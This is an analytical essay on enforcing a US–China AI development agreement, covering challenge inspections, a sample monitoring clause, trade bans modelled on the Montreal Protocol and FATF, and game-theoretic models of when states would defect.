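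The two drafts differ most on challenge inspections. Under the earlier one, eight votes on a 15-member council would decide, so neither Washington nor Beijing could stop an inspection alone. Under the later one, each could veto an inspection of its own territory, at least until the council grew. Scher and colleagues model their procedure on the Chemical Weapons Convention, which requires 31 votes to stop an inspection, but they require only one, presumably because neither great power would accept being outvoted. They partly make up for this by giving both countries all the monitoring data and the right to run their own verification. Still, the government most able to break the agreement could block the inspection most likely to expose a breach, and its veto would not technically count as a refusal.

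Both drafts also cap challenge inspections at 20 a year in each country and allow 24 hours for access. That is much shorter than the chemical weapons timetable, but still long enough to erase data.

Very little happens automatically after a finding. The council "can take actions" but does not have to. The main threat is in the article on Protective Actions, which permits any party to sabotage or bomb another state's AI facilities on credible evidence that it is pursuing superintelligence. Under the article, states should try sanctions first where time allows. The attacker must publish its reasons and the conditions under which it will stop, and the council reviews the attack afterwards. Since force may come before any finding, a false alarm could lead to damage that no review would repair. Scher and colleagues argue that spelling out the threat makes deterrence clearer and lets the text limit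 abuse. They may be right about the clarity, but two nuclear powers would surely hesitate to attack each other whatever the text permitted.

The exit article goes further than any historical precedent that Scher and colleagues could readily find. A state that left would have a year to hand over its large chip clusters and chipmaking equipment or disable them under supervision, and Protective Actions would still apply to it afterwards. If this worked, it would remove the main reason to leave. But it depends on the cooperation of the departing government, a weakness that Kyoto shared, and the text doesn't specify the order in which clusters must be handed over or disabled. The remote disabling in the later version would help, unless the owner had already found a way around it.

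The Conditional AI Safety Treaty has a different gap, because it does not settle what happens when the safety institutes cannot tell whether a model is safe. Scholefield and colleagues want the institutes to be convinced that a model poses no unacceptable risk, which puts the burden of proof on the developer. Yet the pause takes effect only if the institutes determine that the risk is unacceptable. They also report that current tests cannot certify a model as safe, so the institutes would often be neither convinced that a model was safe nor able to show that it was dangerous. A rule that development stops unless the institutes are satisfied by a set date would close the gap.

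It is also unclear whose judgement would count. Scholefield and colleagues expect that an institute may be able to examine the most sensitive models only in its own country, with the others recognising its results. An American institute would then decide whether to trigger a pause for American companies, and a Chinese institute would decide for Chinese companies. An earlier version, in Existential Risk Observatory's *Proposing the Conditional AI Safety Treaty*, set the trigger at getting "too close to loss of control", which two rival institutes would find even harder to apply in the same way. Scholefield and colleagues list no penalty for a state that ignores a pause and leave enforcement to the states themselves.

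### A sample clause and a false alarm

For the reference agreement, in which the United States and China declare large training runs and monitor each other's, a clause in plain words might read as follows:

1. Every declared data centre stays in contact with a joint monitoring office through two independent links.
2. If both links fail for more than an hour, the office tells both governments. It records the time and does not judge the cause.
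3. Within 48 hours the host must either admit inspectors, who check the seals and count the chips, or switch the site off and let the inspectors confirm it.
4. If the host does neither, the licences of all chips at the site lapse, and the host country loses the use of its chips in the neutral data centre abroad. Only the two governments together can postpone this, once, for up to seven days.
5. Either government may ask to inspect any other site and must give its reasons. The host has 24 hours to admit the inspectors, under the same penalty. Each request entitles the other side to one extra request of its own.
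6. All penalties end 24 hours after inspectors report that the site is in order, unless both governments agree to prolong them.
7. A party may leave on 12 months' notice. Every rule applies until the last day, penalties already due remain due, and the party gets its chips abroad back only after inspectors have confirmed a full year of compliance.

The fourth paragraph uses the reversed default from the Iran deal, but applies it to one site at a time. The sixth ends penalties automatically, which the snapback does not do. The last addresses exits like Canada's, because the other side already holds what the departing state would lose.

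Suppose that a flood cuts both cables to a Chinese data centre containing 5% of the country's AI chips. The office sends its notice an hour later. China invites the inspectors, who arrive the next day, find the seals unbroken and all the chips present, and leave. The site keeps running throughout, and China faces no penalty. Nobody needs to know what the chips did during the outage, because 5% of the country's chips could complete only about 1% of a forbidden run in 48 hours. A test that only suggested a breach would be a worse trigger, because so many such alarms are false.

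A national network failure is much harder to handle. If every site lost its connection at once, 48 hours would be enough to complete 22% of a forbidden run, and inspectors could not reach every site in time. As written, the clause would make China either switch off most of its AI systems, including any that hospitals and banks relied on, or lose its licences because of an accident. It would also give a hostile intelligence service a reason to cause the failure. One remedy is to let the host keep a quarter of its chips running in such an emergency, provided it switches off the rest. A forbidden run would then take at least 36 days, giving inspectors several weeks to visit the sites.

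The fifth paragraph could penalise an innocent country, and better drafting may not solve this. Suppose American analysts mistake a Chinese codebreaking centre for a hidden AI cluster and ask to see it, but China will not let them inside. If the building draws one megawatt, enough for roughly 1,000 advanced chips, China could show that the site is too small to matter by letting inspectors measure its power supply from outside. If it draws 50 megawatts, China must either reveal one of its most sensitive facilities or accept a penalty for something it did not do.

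## Trade and market access as the penalty

A government that will not open a building to foreign inspectors may still want to buy chips from their countries. An agreement can use this demand by letting its members trade AI chips, cloud computing or AI products only with states that a common body has certified as compliant. Any state that wants the trade must then supply evidence of its compliance, as it would under a clause that penalises refusing an inspection. The restriction also penalises states that stay outside the agreement, unlike the penalties discussed so far, which apply only to members.

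### The ban in the Montreal Protocol

The best-known example is the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phased out chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) and other chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. Manufacturers used CFCs in products such as refrigerators and air conditioners. A country outside the treaty could have kept making them, taken customers from member countries and still benefited from the ozone layer that those countries were protecting.

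The Montreal Protocol banned trade in CFCs with non-members. The UN Environment Programme's online text of *Article 4* sets out the ban and its later amendments. Members had to stop importing the main CFCs from non-members on 1 January 1990 and stop exporting to them three years later. They also had to list products containing CFCs, such as refrigerators, and stop importing those from non-members. A further ban would have covered goods made with CFCs but not containing them, such as electronics cleaned with a CFC solvent. Experts judged that ban impracticable, and the members never adopted it.

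The article exempts any non-member if a meeting of the parties finds it in full compliance and it has submitted data to show this. The ban therefore applied to countries whose conduct nobody could check, whether or not they objected to the treaty. The exemption originally covered only imports from exempted countries, and the members later extended it to exports.

The threat also applied to members that lagged behind. The Global Atmosphere Division (1993) explained in an official fax that parties had until a set date to ratify an extension of the treaty or submit their data on the newly added chemicals. Those that did neither would count as non-parties for these chemicals and lose the trade in them. Trade in the chemicals required import and export licences, according to the World Trade Organization's *Vienna Convention and Montreal Protocol on protecting the ozone layer*, so customs officers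 had documents to check.

A ban like this becomes more powerful as more countries join. Suppose a country would gain 10 by staying outside, and its trade in the banned goods with the whole world is worth 30. If members account for a fifth of that trade, the country loses only 6 by staying out, so it has no reason to join. Once they account for more than a third, it loses more than 10 and joins, which adds its own market to the ban and increases the loss for the next country that stays out. If a large member leaves, the loss from staying out shrinks, and other members may leave too.

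### What the ban contributed

The economist Scott Barrett gives the Montreal Protocol's ban on trade with non-members much of the credit for the treaty's success. In *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement* (2008), he points out that no country ever had to impose the ban, because the threat was enough. Governments believed the threat because carrying it out would have helped the countries that did so. If members cut production but kept buying from non-members, factories would move to those countries, and members would lose the industry without saving the ozone layer. Banning the trade would prevent this.

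The trade ban was one of several factors that supported compliance. From 1990, rich members paid developing countries' costs of complying through a fund that had collected $2.27 billion by July 2007. Barrett also concedes that the starting conditions were unusually favourable. Ozone loss harmed every country, replacing the chemicals was fairly cheap, and their manufacturers were best placed to make and sell the replacements.

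Sunstein (2011), in *Of Montreal and Kyoto*, puts more weight on these conditions. He argues that the United States supported the Montreal Protocol and rejected the Kyoto Protocol on climate because of how it saw its own costs and benefits. The two explanations are compatible, since Sunstein's covers why the largest producer wanted a treaty and Barrett's covers why reluctant countries then followed. Because nobody ever used the ban, and the fund came soon after it, the evidence cannot show how many countries joined because of the ban.

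Barrett doubted that trade bans would work as well for climate change. A ban has to be severe to change a government's mind, but the more severe it is, the less willing other countries are to impose it. A country that regards the agreement as unfair may retaliate and start a trade war. The penalty must apply to members that cheat as well as to countries that never join, or a country could escape it by joining and then not cutting its emissions. Governments that expect real penalties may also make weaker promises.

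### Certifying countries

In *International Governance of Civilian AI*, Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023) propose an International AI Organization that would certify countries rather than companies. To be certified, a country would have to write the international standards into its laws and show that it could enforce them. It might, for example, have to license any training run above 10^24 operations, any company training large models and any data centre with more than 1,000 advanced chips. Members would refuse to import goods whose supply chains involve AI from uncertified countries, and could also refuse to sell those countries chips.

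Each laboratory's own government would inspect it, so foreign officials would not need to see its code. A small country without a regulator could ask the organisation to monitor its companies. Trager and colleagues expect national inspection to protect commercial secrets better than international inspection would, although writing good standards requires some knowledge of how the best models work.

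Shipping and aviation already work this way. If a country falls short of the International Maritime Organization's standards, other countries can detain its ships or turn them away from port. The United States can bar a country's airlines if its regulators fall below the international aviation standard, and China accepts foreign crew licences only if they meet the same standard. Both countries are therefore used to judging other countries' regulators, at least where neither fears that the other will gain a decisive lead.

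Under the proposal, a country must impose the trade restrictions itself to be certified. Punishing a violator usually requires governments to agree to act, and each would prefer that the others bore the cost. Under this rule, the restrictions apply automatically, and governments would have to act together to avoid them. Trager and colleagues accept that this would make the agreement harder to launch, and that it could start to collapse if a few key markets, or even one, left.

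The proposal would do little for the reference agreement, in which the United States and China declare large training runs. It covers only civilian AI, not systems that governments build for their armed forces or intelligence services. A country that regulated its companies properly would keep its certificate even if it carried out a secret training run in a military data centre. Inspectors would still have to look for that run, and the threat of losing trade would matter only if they found it.

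### A blacklist that banks enforce

Robert Trager, a political scientist at Oxford, returned to the idea this week in a Foreign Affairs essay (Trager 2026). He sees little hope for now of a binding treaty between Washington and Beijing on the pace of AI development, but thinks governments could set up a standards body within months. They would model it on the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an anti-money-laundering body that the G7 created in 1989 with a short paragraph in a summit declaration.

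The FATF assesses whether a country's laws and regulators stop money laundering and terrorist financing, without inspecting banks itself. It puts countries that fall short on a grey list or, in the worst cases, a black list. Its members must require extra scrutiny of transactions with blacklisted countries. A bank that mishandles a risky client can face fines in the billions and lose the relationships it needs to clear payments in dollars, so banks often stop doing business with blacklisted countries altogether. Grey-listed countries face higher costs and less investment. Once a country is listed, much of the punishment happens without any further decision by a government.

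Trager regards the FATF as especially effective at changing what states do. It has grown from 16 members to 40, and about 200 jurisdictions have committed to its standards. According to Trager and colleagues, 76% of countries complied with its 40 recommendations in 2022, compared with 36% in 2012. Those figures measure whether countries have adopted the rules, but Trager and colleagues note that trends in money laundering itself are very hard to measure, so nobody can be sure how much the rules have prevented. Business Standard's *Global governance gap* (2026) adds that countries apply the rules with varying effectiveness, and that criminals could use AI to find the weakest places.

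The same gap between rules and practice would matter for AI. Trager argues that a standards body could easily verify that a country had adopted its standards, because laws are public. It could read American statutes and executive orders to see whether companies must report AI incidents, without any on-site inspection. But reading the law would not reveal whether a regulator had ignored a forbidden training run at a favoured company. Trager also proposes that the body collect data from the companies that supply computing power to frontier models and make information-sharing agreements with developers. This would help, although the data would come from the companies whose conduct was in question.

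The FATF has also been much harder on weak countries than on strong ones. In 2025 its blacklist consisted of North Korea, Iran and Myanmar. Its reviewers found in 2016 that the United States did not meet its standard for identifying the real owners of companies, but it never put the United States on its blacklist or its grey list. It suspended Russia's membership in 2023 after the invasion of Ukraine, yet by the end of 2025 it had not blacklisted Russia, despite Ukrainian requests. An AI body on the same model could probably push middle-sized countries into regulating their data centres, but it would be much less likely to ever refuse a certificate to the United States or China.

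### What a chip ban would be worth

The supply of AI chips looks unusually useful for enforcement because so few countries control it. Trager names several points where a single country could hold up production. The Netherlands makes the most advanced lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon, and Germany makes precision optics for the industry. South Korea makes memory, while Japan and Taiwan supply essential chipmaking materials. Foreign Affairs published an estimate that American companies control about 70% of the world's AI computing power and Chinese companies about 10%.

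China has nevertheless found ways around American limits on chip sales. Within a year of Washington tightening them, the Chinese company SMIC was making 7-nanometre chips for a Huawei phone, according to the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn’t*. The institute concludes that the controls moved the capability elsewhere and did not stop it. Financial Radars' *Op-Ed* (2026) summarises reporting by the journalist Sebastian Mallaby that Chinese companies have also rented computing power in foreign data centres. A ban that covered chips but not cloud services would therefore leave a large loophole.

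China is still short of chips in December 2026, but it is not far behind in AI. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese models trail American ones by six to seven months, and that the gap would be 13 to 14 months if Chinese developers could not follow closely behind. These developers train on the output of American models, copy proven methods and read what American researchers publish. A trade ban that ended all of this would set China back about seven months, in addition to the effect of the lost chips. No ban could end all of it, because Chinese developers could still read research that Americans publish online.

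Losing access to foreign chips hurts a country less as it learns to make its own. Suppose a forbidden run would bring a government a gain of 100 if undiscovered, and being cut off from foreign chips would cost it 90 a year until it could replace them. If replacing them took ten years, the loss would be 900, and a 10% chance of discovery would be enough to deter the run. If it took one year, the loss would be 90, and the chance of discovery would have to exceed 53%. Inspectors would therefore need to be much more likely to discover the run, even though the agreement had not changed.

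Substitutes for American chips weaken the threat of a chip ban by making exclusion less damaging, whereas each improvement in CFC substitutes strengthened the Montreal Protocol by making compliance cheaper. A government that expects a ban will also start working on substitutes early, and Beijing seems to be doing so. ChinaFile's *Chips and Soybeans* noted in September 2025 that China's internet regulator had once again told companies not to buy Nvidia chips.

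The threat might still be useful for getting an agreement signed. Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argue that Beijing will not accept a slowdown that leaves it permanently in second place, so Washington should be ready to threaten to throttle trade if China refuses a mutual slowdown. But a state that joined under such a threat would have strong reason to build its own supply chain while it complied, and to reconsider its membership once that supply chain was in place.

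### Who pays for the ban

Members of the Montreal Protocol protected their own industries by restricting trade with non-members. A ban on chip sales instead hurts the companies of the state that imposes it, because they lose customers. Those companies will probably lobby against the ban, and the target state will probably retaliate.

In August 2025, the Trump administration let Nvidia and AMD resume selling some AI chips to China in return for 15% of the revenue, a share that Nvidia's chief executive had negotiated down from 20%, according to Bauerle Danzman's *A Strategy of Extraction* (2026). On 30 October, the United States suspended a rule against selling to the unlisted subsidiaries of blacklisted Chinese companies, and in exchange China paused its limits on exports of rare earths, the metals that many high-tech products need (TBPN Digest, *Former NSC official Chris McGuire on the US-China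 tech freeze*, 2025). On 8 December, Trump announced that American companies could sell China more powerful chips in return for a 25% share. Chinese authorities reportedly planned to limit the purchases (FDD, *Rolling Back Export Controls, U.S. Offers China Powerful AI Chips*, 2025).

By the end of that year, Washington was holding back new export controls to protect the truce, even in response to Chinese cyberespionage, according to Just Security's *U.S.-China Competition Accelerates Across the Tech Stack* (2026). If the United States would not risk the truce over spying, it might not risk one over an ambiguous report about a training run. The controls were unilateral US policy, not part of a treaty, so the president could bargain them away without breaking a promise to anyone. A treaty would make that harder, but it would not change the interests of Nvidia or of the companies that depend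 on rare earths.

Estimates of the cost depend on how much trade stops. McFaul's *How To Manage Tech Competition with China* estimates that a sharp break with the Chinese economy would cost more than $1 trillion in lost American sales over ten years. A ban on AI chips alone would cost far less, though China could respond in any sector.

Import bans are more credible because a government that refuses unsafe foreign AI services also protects its own companies from less regulated competitors. Countries that make no chips can also use them. PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026) summarises a proposal by Gordon LaForge and Robert Orr for countries such as India, Japan, Brazil and the members of the European Union to open their combined markets only to AI companies that accept independent audits and testing before release. An American company that ignored Washington's voluntary accord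 might still accept these conditions to keep its customers in those markets.

It is hard to know which goods to stop at the border. A regulator can tell who runs a chatbot that is openly on sale, but if a factory abroad used an uncertified model to design a car, nothing in the car would show it. The Montreal experts thought a ban on goods of this kind impracticable. Trager and colleagues would ban them as well, though they acknowledge that software is harder to control than physical products. A ban limited to AI services would be easier to enforce but would put less pressure on a country that mostly used its models at home.

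### Two clubs

A trade ban also loses force if the excluded countries can form their own club. In July 2026 China announced the World AI Cooperation Organization, with 38 member countries, to help developing countries adopt AI (Perfil's *El lastre geopolítico de la gobernanza de la IA*). The organization will also invest in infrastructure and transfer technology. Every founding member is a partner in China's Belt and Road building programme. The US State Department was reportedly preparing to press its partners to choose a side in the AI competition (Prothom Alo's *এআই ‘শাসনব্যবস্থায়’ ভূরাজনীতির টানাপোড়েন*).

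If an American club and a Chinese one each traded mainly among themselves, neither could threaten the other with a large loss of trade. In the earlier example, a country joined once members accounted for more than a third of its trade. Under that rule, a country that did 80% of its AI business with China would not join an American-led club, however good its standards were. Trager thinks both powers would probably join a single body, especially if their trading partners did. That seems possible if the body starts with countries that trade heavily with both, but unlikely if either power designs it.

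The United States has already tried sorting countries on its own. The Biden administration's diffusion rule of January 2025 put countries into tiers with different access to American chips, and in May the Trump administration announced that it would repeal the rule. A country that had changed its laws to reach a higher tier would have learned after four months that the tiers would be repealed. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), a foreign policy think tank, recommended that any replacement keep some version of the tiers and use chips as leverage, while treating partners such as India and Poland better.

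### A treaty that outlived its enforcement

The World Trade Organization (WTO), whose members agree to limit tariffs and other trade barriers, shows both how well a trade penalty can work and how it can stop working. In 2002 the United States imposed tariffs on imported steel. The European Union complained, and a WTO panel and then the WTO's appeals body ruled that the tariffs broke WTO rules. The ruling entitled the EU to impose its own tariffs, and it chose to target products such as citrus fruit from Florida, a state that had decided the previous presidential election. President George W. Bush lifted the steel tariffs in December 2003, shortly before the EU's were due to begin. Barrett stresses that neither side considered leaving the WTO during the dispute, because both gained so much from membership.

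The system depended on the appeals body, which needs three judges to hear a case. The United States blocked all new appointments, complaining that the judges had exceeded their powers, and since December 2019 the body has had too few members to hear appeals. A government that loses before a panel can now keep the ruling from becoming binding by appealing it. The United States did this with another set of steel tariffs, which it had imposed in 2018. A panel ruled against them in December 2022, and the United States appealed the next month and kept the tariffs.

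The EU, China and other WTO members agreed in 2020 to settle appeals among themselves by arbitration, and the EU had already answered the 2018 tariffs with its own without waiting for a ruling. But governments have stayed in the WTO because most trade still follows its rules, and leaving would give up the benefits without bringing the judges back. An AI agreement could decay in the same way, keeping all its members but losing the ability to punish a breach.

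An AI certification body would be open to the same tactic if one government could block the appointment of its reviewers. The rule that members must write the trade restrictions into their own laws would help, because those laws would still apply while the body was paralysed. But nobody could update the list of certified countries, so a country already on it could cheat without losing its certificate. Certificates could expire after, say, two years, as chip licences would, so that a great power that paralysed the body would lose its own certificate along with everyone else's. But if that power's companies supplied most of the chips, the other members would probably suspend their laws rather than go without chips.

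## Whether states would stay in the agreement

Trade under WTO rules earns governments money every day, which gives them a reason to stay. The reference agreement would benefit its members less visibly, by making a disaster less likely, and the reward for breaking it first could be very large. Whether members stayed would depend mostly on how big a head start they could expect from breaking it first.

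### Fast detection in place of patience

Quick retaliation can keep even an impatient government in compliance. Suppose two rivals each gain 3 a year while both comply. A country that cheats gains 5 a year until the other notices, after which both go back to racing and gain 1 a year each. Suppose also that each government values a gain a year from now at only 40% of the same gain today. If the other side takes a year to notice, cheating is worth the equivalent of 3.4 a year, more than the 3 from complying, so the government cheats. If the other side notices within a month, cheating is worth only about 1.3 a year. The break-even delay is about nine months. Inspectors can speed up detection, and if a response follows, this has much the same effect as making a government care more about the future.

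Even a fast response will not sustain cooperation if both governments know when the game will end. Nobody can retaliate after the last round, so both cheat in it. Complying in the second-to-last round therefore brings no later benefit, so both cheat there too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. If nobody knows when the game will end, sufficiently patient players can cooperate indefinitely, a result known as the folk theorem.

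*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) points out that AI may bring a last round of its own. In the paper's model, artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that could replace people in most economic and military tasks, arrives once, at a date nobody knows, and ends the game.

In the simplest version, two countries choose once between developing AGI carefully and hurrying. Hurrying against a careful rival raises a country's chance of being first, but it harms both countries because hurried development is more dangerous. Suppose being first is worth 100 and being second 20, and hurrying alone raises the chance of being first from 50% to 70%. Hurrying then gains a country 16 on average, before subtracting the harm from the added danger. If that harm is 10 for each country, both hurry, although both would do better if neither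 did. If it is 20, neither gains by hurrying alone.

In the repeated version, AGI may arrive in any round, and each round without it brings a smaller return. If one country hurries, both hurry from then on. In this example, the shared cost is still 10, and a round without AGI returns 3 to each country if both are careful, 2 to each if both hurry, and 4 to a country that hurries alone. Keeping to the agreement is better by 15.6 if AGI has a 10% chance of arriving in each round, and by 2 if the chance is 50%. At 90%, hurrying is better by 4.5, because AGI will probably arrive before the other country can retaliate.

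A round in this model lasts as long as a country takes to notice a breach and respond. If AGI had a 90% chance of arriving within two years, at a constant rate, cooperation would be hopeless with two-year rounds but could hold with monthly ones, because the chance of AGI arriving in any given month would be only about 9%.

### What breaking first is worth

Aarne and Petrie built a simpler model to ask whether states would abandon an agreement that relies on flexHEGs, the supervised chips described earlier. It has four terms:

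- U(C) is the value to a state of an agreement that both sides keep. Aarne and Petrie set it at 1, so the other values are multiples of it.
- U(W) is the value of winning an AI race without a catastrophe.
- P(doom) is the probability that an uncontrolled race ends in a catastrophe for both sides, such as a great-power war or the loss of control over AI. This outcome has a value of 0, and so does losing the race.
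- P(W|D) is the probability that a state wins the race if it defects first.

A state that defects expects U(W) × (1 − P(doom)) × P(W|D). It does better by staying when that product is below 1.

Aarne and Petrie suggest that U(W), the value a government places on winning, might be at most 1.5 and P(doom) at least 0.1. The limit on P(W|D) is then 1/(1.5 × 0.9), or about 0.74, so a state would stay unless defecting first gave it a higher chance of winning than that. If U(W) is 2, the limit falls to 0.56. Two equal rivals who started racing at the same time would each have a 50% chance, so even a small head start could make defecting worthwhile. With U(W) still at 2, a P(doom) of about 0.33 would bring the limit back up to roughly 0.75.

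The paper's value of 1.5 for U(W) is a compromise between a government that values territory and resources in proportion to their size, for which U(W) would be between 2 and 10, and one content with its current position, for which it would be close to 1. For P(doom), the paper starts from a 2023 survey of 2,778 machine learning researchers, in which the median respondent put the chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction at 5% or more. It then adjusts upwards, because the survey question covered futures with international cooperation as well as without it. But the model depends on what governments believe, and a survey of researchers is weak evidence of that.

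Monitoring cannot push P(W|D), the chance that a defector wins, much below 0.5, because two equal rivals would still have equal odds even if a breach were discovered at once. If U(W) × (1 − P(doom)) is more than 2, where U(W) is the value of winning and staying in the agreement is worth 1, monitoring alone cannot prevent defection. A government with a U(W) of 5 would defect unless it put P(doom) above 60%. Penalties could still help. With U(W) at 3 and P(doom) at 0.1, defecting at equal odds is worth 1.35, so a penalty would have to take away 0.35, about a third of the value of the agreement. It would be hard to impose a loss that large with a deposit of chips or a trade ban.

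#### A correction to the threshold

If racing is dangerous enough, a state should stay in the agreement however good its odds of winning. When P(W|D) is 1, its highest possible value, defecting is worth U(W) × (1 − P(doom)), which is below 1 when P(doom) is above 1 − 1/U(W). Aarne and Petrie's paper prints this threshold as 1/U(W), apparently by mistake. The two expressions agree only when U(W) is 2. If U(W) is 5, the correct threshold is 0.8 and the printed one is 0.2. At a P(doom) of 0.25, the printed threshold would then wrongly make the agreement look safe, because a state certain to win would expect 3.75 from defecting. If U(W) is 1.5, the printed threshold is too high, at 0.67 instead of 0.33. The mistake does not affect the 0.74 limit.

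Even the correct threshold is somewhat optimistic. A state certain of winning could slow down and take more care, which would lower P(doom) and make defecting attractive again. Aarne and Petrie acknowledge that their model leaves this out.

#### Leaving because the other side might

If each state prefers to stay in the agreement when the other stays and to race when the other races, the agreement is what *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an online essay, calls a stag hunt. It is then stable for both to stay, but also for both to race, so a state might leave just because it expects its rival to.

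The larger the head start from defecting first, the less suspicion an agreement can survive. Take U(W) at 1.5 and P(doom) at 0.1 again, and let P(W|D) be 0.7, just inside the limit. Staying is worth 1 if the rival stays but only 0.41 if the rival defects first. Defecting is worth 0.95 if the rival stays and 0.68 if both defect together. A state would therefore leave if it saw more than about a 17% chance that its rival was about to. With P(W|D) at 0.6, it would tolerate a chance of up to 58%. Faster detection shortens the head start, so it helps even when the agreement already passes the basic test, because it makes a false rumour less likely to end the agreement.

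### Why an agreement without locks might last longer

Aarne and Petrie think verification-only agreements would probably be more stable than ruleset agreements, even though a lock seems the obvious way to stop a state from leaving. They argue that stability depends on how far ahead the first defector can get, and that locks may increase that lead.

Under a verification-only agreement, neither side's chips are locked. If one side defects, the other can start racing as soon as it finds out, so P(W|D), the defector's chance of winning, stays fairly close to 0.5. Under a ruleset agreement, the chips have locks, and a state may spend years secretly working out how to disable its own. Once it succeeds, its rival must find a way around the locks too or get new rules approved, which may require the defector's signature. If P(W|D) were 0.6 without locks and 0.8 with them, defecting would be worth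 0.81 in the first case and 1.08 in the second. These probabilities are illustrative, and Aarne and Petrie do not estimate either.

The comparison changes if a state has to open each device by hand, because it would gain computing power slowly and inspectors would have time to notice. The danger is a software flaw like the one mentioned earlier, which would open many devices at once. Aarne and Petrie think the mere possibility of such a flaw might make a ruleset agreement unacceptable to some major states.

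Negotiators could let each government unlock its own chips after giving public notice, for example 30 days in advance. The victim of a breach could then respond within a month, without needing its rival's signature. But any government could use the same procedure to leave the agreement, and 30 days could be too long to wait if the defector was moving quickly.

Aarne and Petrie allow one exception to their conclusion. If a state could do catastrophic damage or gain a decisive advantage by breaking the rules very briefly, a response would come too late and only a lock would help. With monitoring close to real time, this exception would probably apply only if the state could succeed within hours, which did not seem plausible to them in 2025.

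### Sudden collapse

Locks have another advantage over monitoring alone. When a verification-only agreement ends, its members can use every chip they have accumulated for the work it prohibited. Aarne and Petrie call this a compute overhang and warn that it could start an extremely rapid and dangerous race.

Nuclear arms control has a slower version of this problem. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic nuclear weapons, expired in February 2026. According to *Nuclear Weapons Without Limits* (Knox, 2026), the two countries could field hundreds more weapons within weeks and double their deployed forces within a few years. An expert interviewed by Tufts Now (2026) expected Russia to need months to a few years to load additional warheads onto existing missiles, and five to ten years to build new delivery systems. By contrast, a data centre can switch from permitted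 to forbidden work as soon as its owner loads different software.

Plan A, a proposal from the AI Futures Project, shows how large the overhang could become. The project is a nonprofit research group that wants to delay superintelligence until 2040, as Axios' *First look* (2026) reported. The United States and China would pause improvements in AI software but keep building data centres, partly because extra computing power would let developers use safer but less efficient methods. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* examines what would happen if the deal failed. Under the plan, total computing power would grow about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that each tenfold increase makes an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly design better AI systems, about five times faster. An explosion that would have taken a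 year without the deal would take about two weeks if the deal failed in 2033, and less than a day if it failed in 2040.

If those estimates are roughly right, they undermine the case for verification-only agreements, because the exception that Aarne and Petrie thought implausible becomes a realistic possibility. Inspectors who took three days to confirm a breach could be too late. The estimates are speculative, though. Forethought's own essay says that a shortage of computing power might prevent a software-driven explosion if nobody paused, in which case the build-up of computing power during a pause could create a danger that would not otherwise exist.

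Governments might also be less willing to start a more dangerous race. If the overhang raised P(doom) from 0.1 to 0.4 and U(W) were 1.5, even a state certain of winning would expect only 0.9 from defecting, so it would stay. Aarne and Petrie notice this effect too. But an agreement that lasts longer because its collapse would be worse is not necessarily safer. For example, a verification-only agreement with a 10% chance of collapsing into a race with a 40% chance of catastrophe would carry an overall risk of 4%. A ruleset agreement with a 25% chance of collapsing into a race with a 10% chance of catastrophe would carry a risk of 2.5%.

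#### Destroying the overhang

Plan A's remedy is mutually assured compute destruction. The United States would build its new data centres in Mongolia, within easy reach of Chinese forces, and China would build its own in Canada. The chips would also need regular messages from the rival country to keep running. If one side broke the deal, the other could destroy the violator's data centres and stop sending the messages. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*, an essay by one of the plan's co-authors, describes a variant in which each country destroys its own data centres as it withdraws, so that neither needs to bomb the other's. Both would then return to smaller reserves of chips, in the same proportions as before the deal.

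Forethought doubts that a government would actually destroy a rival's data centres. The United States does not launch a nuclear attack on Russia because Russia would retaliate. By the same logic, China would not destroy American data centres because the United States would destroy Chinese ones. The exchange would also weaken China relative to the United States. Under Plan A, China would have a little over half as much computing power as the United States in 2040, but after an exchange the reserves would leave it with only a tenth as much. China would lose most of its data centres, and eventually factories too, to punish a rival that might already have copied its new model elsewhere.

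Forethought suggests programming highly reliable AI systems to bomb the data centres without human approval once the overhang is large enough. That would make the threat more believable, but a false alarm could destroy a large part of two economies before anyone checked it. Its other suggestion is to pause the growth of computing power and let software improve slowly, which would keep the overhang small. But better software leaks to secret projects more easily than chips do, and developers would have less computing power to use on methods that are easier to monitor.

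### How reliable a lock has to be

The comparison so far has assumed that a lock either works or is broken, but a lock might hold only some of the time. In the example used here, a state does better by defecting if there is no lock. With U(W) at 1.5, P(doom) at 0.1 and P(W|D) at 0.85, defecting is worth about 1.15 and staying is worth 1.

Now suppose that only one attempt in five to break the lock succeeds, and that a failed attempt leaves the state where it was, minus a penalty. With no penalty, an attempt is worth 0.2 × 1.15 + 0.8 × 1, or about 1.03, so the state would still try. A penalty of about 0.04, or 4% of the value of the agreement, is enough to make staying the better choice. The penalty has to grow quickly as the lock gets worse:

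| Attempts that succeed | Penalty needed for a failed attempt |
|---|---|
| 5% | 0.01 |
| 20% | 0.04 |
| 50% | 0.15 |
| 80% | 0.59 |

These figures are an illustration and do not come from Aarne and Petrie. In this example, any lock, however good, needs some penalty, because a state that loses nothing by failing may as well try. Inspectors must notice failed attempts for the penalty to work. If they noticed only half, the penalty for the lock that a state can defeat one time in five would have to double to about 0.07. If they noticed none, the state could keep trying, and it would have an 89% chance of succeeding within ten independent attempts.

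A lock that holds the other side back for longer also makes successful tampering more valuable. If it raised P(W|D) from 0.85 to 0.95, the penalty needed with the one-in-five lock would still be small, again about 0.07. A fairly reliable lock with a modest penalty for tampering can therefore keep states in an agreement when monitoring alone would not. If monitoring alone could keep P(W|D) at 0.6, the lock would be unnecessary, because defecting would already be worth only 0.81.

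The lock's reliability is hard to judge. Engineers can test it against the attacks they know about, but a state considering a breach may have found one they missed. That state's rival must also trust the lock, because a government that suspected a secret flaw might defect first.

### How long the balance would last

Aarne and Petrie's model describes a single decision, but the odds change while an agreement is in force. In Gan's model of a pause, growing stocks of chips make a secret breakout faster and faster, until the monitoring needed to deter one costs more than either country gains by cooperating.

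In the main example, this happens 18.9 months into the pause, when the time available to respond falls below 6.9 months. If a country needs one month to restart development after discovering a breach, it happens after 14.8 months, and if it needs two months, after 10.9. This suggests, roughly, that under conditions like those in the example, a clause with automatic consequences that saved a divided government two months of argument could add about eight months to the agreement's life.

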